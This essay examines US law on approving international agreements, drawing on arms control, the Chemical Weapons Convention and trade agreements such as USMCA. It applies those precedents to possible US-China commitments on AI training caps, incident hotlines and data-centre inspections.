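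The rule also covers only obligations. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its shorter-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases and eliminate many of them. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps in October. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) notes that Bush neither consulted the Senate nor told it in advance. The cuts were large, but the rule did not apply because no agreement obliged the United States to make them. A president could probably also limit military AI through a nonbinding joint statement without asking Congress, even if everyone involved called it arms control.

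It is less clear whether the rule covers an agreement that the president makes purely on constitutional authority. The current text restricts action taken "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", and a president could argue that the Constitution is not an Act. (The 1961 version referred to "any other law", which is slightly broader.) This reading fits the words, but it would make the rule very easy to avoid, since presidents can claim some constitutional authority for almost any agreement with a foreign government. Past practice also counts against it, because presidents have submitted most arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties, and Nixon sought legislation for the main exception in 1972.

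### Security agreements without a vote

The United States and the Soviet Union also made several Cold War confidence-building measures without a vote in the Senate:

- In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up the hotline, a direct communications link between the two capitals.
- In September 1971, they agreed to maintain safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation.
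- In May 1972, they signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which told warships and aircraft how to avoid collisions and barred ships from simulating attacks on each other. Kissinger's office's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) list it among the documents from the same summit as the ABM Treaty.

None of these agreements capped troops or weapons. The hotline and the 1971 agreement mainly concerned communication and safety. The agreement on incidents at sea restricted what naval commanders could do with their ships, so a very broad reading of "limit the Armed Forces" might have covered it. But the navy kept all its ships and guns, and the executive branch evidently did not treat rules of conduct as limits on the forces themselves.

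All three agreements were made while the stricter 1961 wording applied. If they did not need Congress's approval then, a similar agreement would be even less likely to need it now.

The two governments sometimes used informal arrangements for real limits on weapons, too. An unwritten understanding allowed them to start keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1963, four years before the Outer Space Treaty made the promise binding. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0.

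### The dispute over who may approve changes

The 1961 rule lets the president choose between a treaty and legislation, but senators have repeatedly tried to narrow that choice. In 1976 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on a resolution declaring that agreements with significant political, military or economic commitments should go to the Senate as treaties. The resolution would have expressed the Senate's opinion without changing the law.

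The dispute sharpened in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow development and testing for its planned missile defence system. Many senators believed the president could not change a treaty's meaning without them. When the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988, it required presidents to interpret the treaty as the Senate and the president had both understood it at the time. It also declared that future arms control agreements should be treaties, and repeated this when it approved later arms control treaties.

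These positions are not fully consistent. The 1988 condition on interpretation allowed a later change if the Senate consented or Congress enacted a statute. The Senate was thus willing to let ordinary legislation change the meaning of an arms treaty while declaring that new agreements should be treaties. The 1961 rule is also a statute, so a declaration by one chamber cannot remove its legislative option.

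Even so, political pressure from the Senate can decide whether an agreement is submitted as a treaty. In 1990 the State Department leaned toward using an executive agreement for the settlement that ended the wartime allies' remaining rights in Germany. It described the subject as technical and argued that the text created no new commitments or risks for the nation as a whole. This framing failed because senators looked at what the agreement did. The Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, rejected the department's argument and insisted on a vote. The president submitted the settlement as a treaty, and the Senate approved it by 98 votes to 0.

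In the 1990s, members of Congress worried that President Bill Clinton would change the ABM Treaty without involving the Senate. The defence act for fiscal 1995 set conditions that any agreement substantively modifying the treaty had to meet before it could bind the United States. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton is Bypassing the Senate on the ABM Treaty* describes these conditions as a way to secure Senate review. A provision proposed for the 1997 act would have required the president to use the treaty power for any substantive modification.

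That proposal led the White House to ask the Justice Department whether only the Senate could approve a substantial change to a treaty. The answer, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements That Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), was no. The argument runs as follows:

1. A treaty can operate both as American law and as a promise to another country.
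2. Congress can override the treaty's effect as American law by passing a later statute, as the Supreme Court has long accepted.
3. The countries that made the promise can change it if they all consent.
4. Congress can therefore authorise the president to negotiate a substantial change with the treaty partners, without a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The opinion explicitly applies this to arms control. It cites the Interim Agreement as a precedent, along with legislation that approved American participation in an early-warning system in the Sinai in 1975 and a peacekeeping force there in 1981. It also relies on the word "or" in the 1961 rule, which lists legislation as an alternative to the treaty power.

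Some legal scholars disagree. Laurence Tribe argued in 1995 that the Constitution's treaty procedure is exclusive, and Westel Willoughby held in an older treatise that Congress has no constitutional power to create or destroy international agreements. The Office of Legal Counsel answered that Congress has its own powers over war, peace and the common defence. It was more tentative here than in its conclusion, calling it "at least arguable" that the war power lets Congress authorise changes to disarmament treaties.

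The precedents also support new agreements better than changes to old ones. The Interim Agreement did not amend an earlier treaty. In the opinion's closest example of a change, President Dwight Eisenhower agreed in 1953 to give up American rights under the peace treaty over Japan's Amami Islands, and Congress accepted this only by implication seven years later. The opinion remains important guidance for the executive branch, but it is not a court ruling, and it expressly leaves open how far the president could go without Congress.

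The political argument continued after the opinion. Clinton's negotiators signed further agreements on the ABM Treaty in September 1997, and Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, gave Clinton until June 1, 1999 to submit them to the Senate (Spring, 1999, *The White House End Run (Again) Around the Senate*). Clinton never did.

Congress's power to authorise changes could be especially useful for an AI treaty, because a limit on training would have to fall as algorithms improved. Amendments to the ABM Treaty required ratification, although a joint commission could settle procedures and consider interpretations. If the Office of Legal Counsel is right, Congress could authorise the president in advance to agree to new AI limits within a stated range, without a Senate vote on each one.

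### How the rule would apply to three AI commitments

Suppose the United States and China made three binding promises: to cap the size of their militaries' AI training runs, to cap the training of the most advanced civilian models, and to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

The hotline is the easiest case because, like the 1971 agreement, it would oblige each government to tell the other about dangerous events and would not reduce or limit anything. The rule covers only reductions and limits, so it would not apply even if officials called the hotline arms control. The law's definition of arms control, in the U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, includes identifying, verifying and inspecting arms as well as limiting them, so an agreement can count as arms control without triggering the rule. The rule could apply if the negotiators added a duty to shut down a military system after an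 incident, since that might take away a capability the armed forces rely on.

The cap on military training runs would probably trigger the rule, which covers limits on the armed forces as well as on armaments. A training run is not a weapon, but the cap would limit what the Pentagon could build. Arms control has limited military research before. The ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of some systems, such as missile defences at sea or in space, as well as their deployment.

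The cap would still have to be militarily significant. It might not be if it were far above anything the Pentagon planned to train. It also might not be if the Pentagon could still buy more powerful models from private companies, because the armed forces would lose little. If the cap covered purchases too, or was low enough to hold back important military systems, the president would need a treaty or new legislation, even if the cap were called a scientific standard.

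The cap on civilian training is the hardest case, because it depends on whether a general-purpose model or a cluster of chips is an "armament of the United States".

An advanced AI model can arguably count as an armament. The statutory definition of arms control covers "armaments of all kinds", which suggests that Congress did not want to limit the term to the weapons of 1961. Such a model could help plan operations, guide weapons or attack computer networks, and also do civilian work. If the rule ignored models because they also had peaceful uses, the president could give up a major military advantage without congressional approval.

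The ABM Treaty shows how an agreement can limit equipment with both civilian and military uses. Its negotiators knew that a powerful enough radar could support missile defence even if a government had built it for air traffic control. They measured a radar's potential by multiplying its average power in watts by its antenna area in square metres. They restricted new radars with a potential above three million, with exceptions for tracking objects in space and for verification. A limit on computation would similarly use a measurable property of the hardware or the training run as a stand-in for what someone might do with it.

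But this precedent doesn't show that the radars were armaments. The treaty also limited interceptor missiles and their launchers, which clearly were armaments, so it would have needed approval even without the radar clause. That clause also supported a limit on weapons, which a stand-alone cap on civilian AI might not do.

The ordinary meaning of "armaments" supports a narrower reading. Armies depend on steel, fuel and trucks, but people do not usually call them armaments. If every product with an important military use counted, the rule could cover many industrial and trade agreements that have little to do with disarmament. The words "of the United States" also seem to refer to the government's own forces and weapons, while companies own most of the advanced civilian models and the chips used to train them.

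Ownership may not fully settle the matter, because a separate part of the same section prevents anyone from using the Act to restrict individuals' lawful possession of firearms. Congress would have had less reason to add that protection if it thought arms control policy could never affect private weapons. This is fairly weak evidence about AI, though, because a rifle, unlike a data centre, is a weapon whoever owns it.

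The rule covers militarily significant limits on forces or armaments. A civilian cap could have enormous military effects, but this is also a weak argument for applying the rule, because military significance alone does not make something an armament.

The most convincing approach is to consider how a system is used and who controls it. There would be a strong case for counting chips that the Pentagon uses to operate weapons as part of its armaments, but a weak one for counting a company's cluster that trains a general-purpose chatbot. A company's model that the armed forces had built into a weapon would fall in between. On this approach, a purely civilian cap would probably fall outside the rule, but a universal cap that also bound the Pentagon could fall inside it because of its effect on the armed forces.

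A civilian cap would probably need a new law to bind companies anyway. If that law included a sentence expressly authorising the United States to accept the international obligation, it could also satisfy the 1961 rule and avoid the argument over armaments.

The argument would matter more if a president tried to carry out the cap using powers that Congress had already granted, such as export controls. An older statute written for another purpose would not easily meet the requirement of "further affirmative legislation", so the president would need new approval if the cap limited American armaments. Otherwise the 1961 rule would not prevent the president from using the older statute, but the president would still need to show that it covered what the companies had to do.

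Courts might not resolve such a dispute. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), members of Congress challenged President Jimmy Carter's termination of a treaty, and four Supreme Court justices concluded that the dispute was a political question that courts should not decide. Congress could still restrict spending. In the late 1990s, it used the annual defence bills to bar the government from spending money to cut nuclear forces to the levels in the START II treaty until that treaty took effect.

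## The Chemical Weapons Convention

The nuclear agreements of 1972 limited weapons that the two governments owned, so they required little of private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in January 1993, required much more. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients are ordinary industrial products. A government can't show that its country's chemical plants make only pesticides and plastics unless outsiders can inspect them. An AI agreement that covered private companies' chips and models would face a similar problem.

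### Declarations and inspections

The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, by their importance to weapons and their range of peaceful uses. Schedule 1 includes sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no commercial use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that also has industrial uses. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

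Companies that make, use or trade more than set quantities of these chemicals must declare their activities every year. Their government passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. Plants that make more than 30 metric tons of certain unlisted chemicals must also register, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003).

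OPCW inspectors then check the declarations through routine inspections, which don't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. They select plants in the lower-risk categories partly at random, and can carry out no more than 20 routine inspections of such plants in the United States each year. Sites that made or stored chemical weapons face much closer scrutiny, including continuous monitoring by instruments.

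A member that accuses another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any facility in that country, declared or not. Governments have been wary of making such requests. In 2003 the United States accused Iran and Sudan of breaking the convention but did not request an inspection of either. American officials argued that inspectors would probably fail to find illicit weapons, and that a clean report could make a guilty country look compliant.

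The burden on American companies was uneven. Many fell below the reporting thresholds, and some had to file only a one-page report. Companies handling large amounts of chemicals that would be very useful in weapons had the heaviest duties. They had to report each year on production, consumption and transfers, and accept at least one initial inspection.

### The ratification fight of 1997

President Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993, but the Senate did not vote on it until April 1997. Only the Foreign Relations Committee was formally responsible for the treaty, but the Armed Services, Intelligence and Judiciary committees also held hearings.

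Jesse Helms, who became chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, opposed the convention. His committee nevertheless recommended approval in 1996, with seven conditions and 11 declarations, in *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. Opponents on the committee argued that hostile countries could cheat without being caught, and warned that a skilled chemical engineer on an inspection team could learn a company's secrets even during a routine visit. The Senate scheduled a vote for September 1996, but the White House withdrew the treaty on the day the vote was due. Helms later recalled in the Congressional Record that it did so because it did not have the 67 votes it needed.

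The main trade associations for chemical and pharmaceutical manufacturers, whose members faced inspection, supported ratification and strongly endorsed the convention's protections for confidential information. They also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join. The convention restricts trade with non-members, and the restrictions were due to tighten over time. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 the ban has also covered Schedule 2 chemicals. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members require a certificate stating how the buyer will use them. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, American companies would have faced these barriers when trading these chemicals with any member country.

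Supporters could therefore make a trade argument for an arms control treaty without renaming it, because the trade restrictions were in the text. Supporters of an AI treaty could make the same argument only if the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

The convention was also due to take effect on April 29, 1997, whether or not the United States had joined, because 65 other countries had ratified it. As that date approached, the White House and key senators negotiated an agreement to bring the convention to the Senate floor. Helms himself introduced the resolution of approval, which contained 33 conditions. The Senate then removed the matter from his committee by unanimous consent. Any senator can block unanimous consent, so Helms could have prevented this step, and that power probably gave the opponents considerable leverage over the conditions.

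The two sides had agreed on 28 of the conditions. The other five would have prevented Clinton from ratifying the treaty, and the Senate struck each of them in a separate vote. It then approved the treaty on April 24 by 74 votes to 26, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour. Although the industry and most Republican senators supported the treaty, it would have failed if eight more senators had voted against it.

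The 28 conditions are almost as long as the treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* points out. Several of them protected companies:

- If the owner of a site refused entry, the government would need a warrant from an American judge.
- No sample collected in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.
- The president had to certify every year that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals were not significantly harming legitimate business.
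- If an OPCW employee leaked an American company's secrets and caused it financial harm, the United States would withhold half its annual contribution until the organisation waived the employee's immunity or the matter was otherwise resolved.

Another condition repeated the Senate's position that militarily significant limits on American arms should be made only by treaty.

### A second round in Congress

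The convention creates duties for governments, so the Senate's approval did not oblige any company to file a report or admit an inspector. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains, the convention has no force as domestic law without legislation from Congress to carry it out.

The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that legislation after replacing the administration's draft with its own. The bill implemented an arms control treaty, but much of its text dealt with crimes, search warrants and lawsuits against the government, which that committee usually handles. An AI bill with long provisions on these subjects could also go to Judiciary, even if its sponsors had expected it to go to Commerce or Armed Services.

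The Senate passed the bill unanimously on May 23, 1997, a month after approving the treaty. Some supporters of the convention disliked parts of the bill and hoped to fix them when the House and Senate negotiated a final text, but they never got the chance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). In October 1998 the House put the Senate's text, unchanged, into a spending bill of more than 900 pages, which Clinton signed on October 21. By then the United States had belonged to the convention for almost 18 months without a law to carry out its duties concerning industry. Clinton did not formally designate the State Department as the national authority for the convention until June 1999.

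Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* sets out how an inspection works. When the OPCW announces a routine visit, the State Department must notify the company within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The company may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". If it does, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. The government must show that the plant is subject to reporting and that the inspectors chose it under the convention's procedures, but it doesn't have to show that the company did anything wrong. For a challenge inspection without consent, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

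An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so companies need not worry that a treaty inspection will become a regulatory one. Inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the convention requires it. A company that believes the inspectors took its trade secrets can sue the United States, and if it makes an initial showing, the government has to disprove the claim. A company that obstructs an authorised inspection can be fined up to $25,000 a day.

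The law also added exemptions that worried the convention's supporters:

- The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such right, so a refusal could put the United States in breach.
- Samples must stay in the country, as the Senate had already required.
- Companies need not report, or admit routine inspectors to check, mixtures with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical.
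- The same exemption covers unlisted organic chemicals that form as by-products and end up in a waste stream. Congress wanted to spare paper manufacturers in particular, but critics argued that the wording was so broad that it ruled out a useful and unintrusive way of taking samples.

Critics feared that other countries would copy the first two exemptions. The law thus gave Congress a second chance to weaken an obligation that the president had already accepted. In an AI treaty, an exemption like the first could let the president bar inspectors from any data centre that did work for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. A foreign government might then doubt that inspections could find a violation where one was most likely.

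### Bond v. United States

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. Over the following months she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison.

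The charge fitted the wording of the 1998 law, which defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The law exempts peaceful purposes, but revenge is not one of them. An appeals court remarked that the definition turned every kitchen cupboard in the country into a potential weapons cache, but it upheld the conviction.

Bond also argued that punishing local assaults was a matter for the states. The precedent against her was *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds under a treaty. The court reasoned that a law that carries out a valid treaty is also valid, even if Congress might not have been able to pass it without the treaty.

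The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2014, but the justices disagreed about why. The majority avoided the constitutional question. It held that courts should not read a federal law to cover purely local crimes unless Congress clearly indicated that the law does so, and it found no such indication in a law written to carry out a treaty on chemical warfare.

Antonin Scalia, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have gone further. He thought the law plainly covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional as applied to her. Scalia argued that the treaty power lets the government make treaties, but that Congress must find the authority to carry them out among its other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that the majority may have stayed silent for several reasons, including that it was satisfied with the 1920 rule.

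This dispute would probably matter little for a law on large AI developers. They sell services across the country, so Congress could almost certainly rely on its power over interstate commerce. Prosecutors had given up the commerce argument in Bond's case, and the court did not consider it.

The majority's reasoning would matter more for how Congress drafts such a law. Suppose the law banned any "dangerous AI system", defined as software that can cause serious harm. If a prosecutor used it against someone who harassed a neighbour with a small model on a home computer, a court could well refuse to read it that broadly. A law that prohibited keeping more than 16 advanced chips outside a monitored facility, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would leave little to interpret and would plainly cover a person with 17 chips in a garage.

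### Inspecting data centres and AI developers

Much of the convention's verification system could be adapted to data centres. Companies could declare large clusters of chips and large training runs, as chemical companies declare production above a threshold. Inspectors could count the chips, check serial numbers and compare electricity use with the declared work. The 1998 law already provides for site-specific agreements that list the computers, data and records that inspectors may examine and those that are off limits. The warrant system could also be adapted, since it comes from constitutional limits on searches that protect AI companies as much as chemical companies.

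Those limits could also make hidden violations hard to investigate. Suppose China suspected a secret training run at a data centre in Texas because satellite images showed new cooling equipment. If the owner refused entry, American officials would have to show a judge probable cause to believe someone had broken the law. Plenty of lawful work also requires new cooling equipment, so the judge might well say no, and China might be unwilling to reveal any better evidence.

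Sample testing carries over to AI much less well. A competent laboratory can identify sarin in a sample, and sarin is just as toxic wherever and whenever someone tests it. No comparable test exists for what an AI model can do, because the result depends on the instructions testers give it, the tools it can use and any further training. A model that fails to design a weapon in a test may succeed when someone more skilled uses it, so a poor result does not prove that it is safe. The developer could also improve the model soon after the inspectors leave.

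Listing is difficult for the same reason. The OPCW can add a chemical to a schedule, and the entry will still describe the same substance decades later. A list of dangerous models would be out of date almost as soon as negotiators agreed on it. They could instead set a threshold for computation, which inspectors can measure more easily, but they would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

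The convention's protections for trade secrets would also be harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can usually verify a chemical plant's declarations without seeing its research data. But if an agreement restricted AI research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, inspectors would have to look at that research, which is often what an AI company most wants to hide. A small chemical sample also has little commercial value, whereas a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is essentially the whole product. Companies would therefore have a strong case for keeping all tests on their own premises, but foreign inspectors would then have to trust equipment they did not control.

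The draft's continuing inspections would also be far more intrusive than anything most chemical companies accepted. They are closer to the inspections of declared chemical weapons sites than to the handful of visits made to commercial plants. A more modest agreement, under which companies declared large training runs and admitted inspectors occasionally, would be much closer to how the convention treats industry.

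The convention offers one way to keep technical rules current. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has cited the convention and its implementing law as authority for later executive agreements with the OPCW on testing how well laboratories analyse samples. If an AI treaty and its implementing law allowed similar agreements, officials could agree on new methods for measuring chips or testing models without returning to the Senate each time, though they could not safely add major new obligations this way.

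The political conditions of 1997 may be the hardest part of the convention to repeat. The convention prohibits toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so chemical companies could keep selling nearly everything they sold before. Plants could still make phosgene for plastics, for example. The United States also gave up little military power, because in 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of its chemical stockpile. A cap on AI training would limit the product itself, even for peaceful uses, and could deprive the armed forces of a capability they want. AI companies might accept declarations and occasional inspections in return for access to foreign markets, but the chemical industry's support for the convention is weak evidence that they would accept a cap.

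Senators also would not necessarily face the same pressure to approve a US-China agreement on AI. The chemical convention was going to take effect even without the United States, and its members would then have restricted trade with American companies. An AI agreement between the US and China could not take effect without the United States, so rejecting it would leave American companies under the rules they already had.

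## Trade agreements with and without a vote in Congress

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Congress then took another 18 months to pass the law implementing it. For trade agreements, Congress created a procedure in which a single bill both approves the agreement and makes the required changes to American law, and each house can pass that bill by simple majority, without amendments. But the law behind this procedure, trade promotion authority, lapsed in 2021, and presidents have made many trade deals without any vote in Congress.

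### From negotiating goals to a final vote

The Constitution gives Congress power over tariffs and foreign commerce, so a president who promises another country lower tariffs needs authority from Congress to cut them. Reciprocal trade laws, beginning in 1934, let presidents make such cuts by proclamation, within set limits. By the 1970s, trade talks increasingly dealt with other barriers, such as health standards and customs procedures, and Congress was unwilling to let presidents change domestic law on those subjects on their own. In the Trade Act of 1974, it instead guaranteed a vote in Congress on the changes they proposed.

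Beth (2016), in *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements*, describes how the procedure worked under its most recent version, which Congress passed in 2015:

1. Congress set the goals. The law listed 13 overall objectives and 21 principal ones, on subjects from agriculture to digital trade. An agreement qualified only if it made progress toward those that applied to it.
2. The president notified Congress at least 90 days before starting negotiations and published the American objectives at least 30 days before.
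3. During the talks, the president and the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, consulted the House Ways and Means Committee, the Senate Finance Committee and other committees whose subjects the agreement affected.
4. The president gave Congress 90 days' notice before signing and published the text at least 60 days before.
5. After signing, the president sent Congress a list of the legal changes the agreement required, and the International Trade Commission, an independent agency, reported on its likely economic effects.
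6. Ways and Means and Finance usually held a "mock markup", an informal session in which they amended a draft of the bill. The president did not have to accept their changes.
7. The president submitted the final bill, which party leaders had to introduce. Committees had 45 days of session to report it, and each house then had 15 more to vote. Debate could last no more than 20 hours, so opponents in the Senate could not filibuster.

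The ban on amendments reassures other governments that Congress will not rewrite the agreed terms. It also keeps the process on schedule, because the two houses can't pass different versions and then fail to reconcile them. Under these rules, Senator Henry Jackson could not have amended the joint resolution on the 1972 nuclear agreement, and the House would not have had to vote on it twice.

Congress can withdraw the procedure if both houses pass resolutions of disapproval within the same 60-day period. Either house can withdraw it for itself if it finds that the president did not consult properly. Only the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee can send these resolutions to the floor, which gives them considerable influence over the negotiations. Each house can also end its use of the procedure by changing its own rules.

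The House did this in 2008. President George W. Bush submitted a bill for a trade agreement with Colombia before the committees had held mock markups, and two days later the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable. Congress approved the agreement only in October 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024). A guaranteed vote is therefore only as firm as the majority's willingness to hold one. Still, Congress has eventually approved every agreement that a president submitted under the procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) points out. (The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed in 2016 and abandoned in 2017, never reached a vote.)

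The 2015 law expired on July 1, 2021, and Congress had not renewed it by December 2026. House Republicans have introduced a bill to revive it, according to the law firm White & Case, and other members have proposed a similar fast track for agreements on critical minerals or with the United Kingdom. The 2015 law itself passed the House by only 218 votes to 208, and the two previous lapses lasted about eight years each. The procedure has been available for only about 11 of the past 32 years, so officials who began negotiating an AI agreement now could not count on having it when they finished.

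### The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in July 2020, is the only free trade agreement that Congress approved under the 2015 law. The three governments signed it in November 2018. Democrats took control of the House two months later, and Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer then negotiated changes with working groups chosen by the Democratic speaker, Nancy Pelosi. The governments signed a revised text on December 10, 2019, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *H.R.5430* (2020).

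The House passed the bill by 385 votes to 41 on December 19, the day after it impeached President Donald Trump. The majority included 193 Democrats and 192 Republicans. The Senate passed it by 89 votes to 10 on January 16, 2020. Eight Democrats, the independent Bernie Sanders and one Republican, Pat Toomey, voted against it.

Congress thus changed the agreement a great deal without amending the bill, but most members had little part in this. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress did not receive the new text before leaders introduced the bill, and that the committees held no mock markup. The procedure shifted bargaining power toward the House leadership, which could decide when the bill moved.

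Senate bills generally go to one committee, but this bill's referral shows that there are exceptions. According to the National Law Review, the parliamentarian sent the Senate's own version to Finance alone, but sent the identical House-passed version to Finance and six other committees, including Foreign Relations and Commerce.

The extra committees did not slow the bill much, because they could not change it. At the Environment and Public Works Committee's meeting, members could vote only on whether to report the bill favourably, according to the U.S. Senate record of the meeting. The Finance Committee approved it 25 to 3, and the full Senate passed it 13 days after receiving it from the House. An AI agreement under the same procedure could cover several committees' subjects without letting them rewrite it.

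Congress approved USMCA but left the decision on renewal largely to the president. The agreement will end in 2036 unless all three governments extend it. At their first joint review, on July 1, 2026, Canada and Mexico supported an extension, but the United States refused to renew the agreement in its current form. The agreement stays in force, and the three governments must now review it every year (Congressional Research Service, *USMCA Joint Review*, 2026).

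The USMCA implementing law required the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to hold a public hearing and report to the House Ways and Means and Senate Finance committees before the review. It does not expressly require Congress to approve the president's decision. Greer briefed the committees behind closed doors in December 2025, and some members asked for a written report.

Talks between the United States and Canada then broke down in August 2026, and Washington imposed 50 percent tariffs on some Canadian goods. Negotiations with Mexico were going better, and President Claudia Sheinbaum said in November that they were "very far along" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). Greer has indicated he wants interim agreements with both countries by the end of the year.

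A review clause in an AI agreement would force governments to revisit its technical limits by a fixed date, but it would also give each one a regular chance to demand concessions on other subjects. Canada, for example, is now negotiating over tariffs under an agreement that was supposed to have settled most of them.

### How a trade clause can limit AI regulation

Article 19.16 of USMCA, in the chapter on digital trade, bears directly on AI. It prohibits a member country from requiring another member's companies to hand over software source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from demanding trade secrets in exchange for access to their markets.

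The article makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require access to code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they protect the code from unauthorised disclosure.

If Canada required every AI developer to deposit its training code with a regulator before selling a model there, the article would probably prevent Canada from applying the rule to an American company. But if a model had already caused an accident, the regulator could demand the relevant code under the exception.

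A law that made regulators examine every powerful model before release would be harder to judge. Canada could argue that each review was an examination of a specific model. The company could reply that the rule would have little effect if an exception for specific cases covered a standing requirement for all models. Both readings are plausible, and companies could use the uncertainty to resist a new law before any panel had ruled on it.

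Much AI regulation would avoid the problem. Regulators can test a model without access to its code by giving it tasks through the developer's servers. A demand for the model's weights might also fall outside the article, because weights are numbers produced by training and not code in the ordinary sense. The article protects only companies from other member countries, so the United States could still require any disclosure from American developers. USMCA also has a separate exception for essential security interests, although a government that relied on it would be making a security argument inside a trade agreement.

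A digital trade chapter can also support AI safety. Companies may be more willing to let foreign regulators examine their systems if a binding rule protects what the regulators learn. USMCA already calls for its members to cooperate and share information on cybersecurity incidents, so a promise to report AI incidents would be a fairly natural addition. But negotiators who mainly want to keep software markets open will tend to treat disclosure as a barrier, while those who have safety testing in mind can write a broader exception for it.

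American politicians have disagreed about these rules since at least October 2023, when the Biden administration's Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew American support in World Trade Organization talks for several of them, including protection for source code and for the free flow of data across borders. The administration argued that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies.

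Republicans on the trade committees objected to the decision. So did Ron Wyden, then the Democratic chair of the Finance Committee, who called it a win for China. Elizabeth Warren and other progressive Democrats welcomed it, so the dispute divided Democrats far more than Republicans. An AI agreement with strong source code protection could win over most Republicans and some Democrats on the Finance Committee but lose the Democrats most eager to regulate AI. Dropping the protection could have the opposite effect, even if both versions were called trade agreements.

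### Trade deals that Congress did not approve

Many trade agreements are made without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) calls them "hybrid" agreements because they rest on an uncertain mixture of the president's own powers and powers delegated by Congress. One study counted 1,225 of them. Most deal with narrow problems, such as rules for exporting beef to Japan or labelling Bolivian spirits.

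Some agreements made without a vote in Congress are much broader. In October 2019 the United States and Japan signed two agreements. One lowered tariffs, and the Trump administration made it under the tariff-cutting power in the 2015 trade law. The other covered digital trade, including source code, data flows and cryptography. The administration called it an "executive agreement" without identifying any legal authority. Members of the House asked what the authority was, but it is unclear whether they received a formal answer. The administration could proceed without Congress because the agreement required no change in American law.

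The Biden administration did something similar with the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, launched in 2022. The participating countries failed to agree on trade itself, but they concluded agreements on supply chains, clean energy, and tax and corruption, as well as one on running the framework, all without a vote in Congress.

The executive branch has described its authority for these agreements inconsistently. The State Department's reports on Indo-Pacific economic agreements cite only the president's constitutional powers. But for the agreement on tax and corruption, the Trade Representative also claimed authority under section 2171, the statute that established that office.

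That claim is fairly weak. The statute gives the Trade Representative "lead responsibility" for trade negotiations but does not mention concluding agreements. Congress wrote much of the statute in laws that also created or renewed the fast-track procedure. It would be odd for Congress to regulate trade agreements in such detail while letting the Trade Representative bypass all of those rules. The executive branch has a better argument when an agreement only commits an agency to use a power it already has, as with the Bolivian spirits. Even then, some members of Congress answer that the power to carry out a promise under existing law is different from the authority to bind the country to it.

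The supply chain agreement may be the closest trade precedent for reporting AI incidents. It set up a network through which governments can alert each other to serious disruptions and coordinate their response. If an AI agreement required governments only to pass on information they already had, officials could point out that the supply chain agreement did much the same without a vote in Congress.

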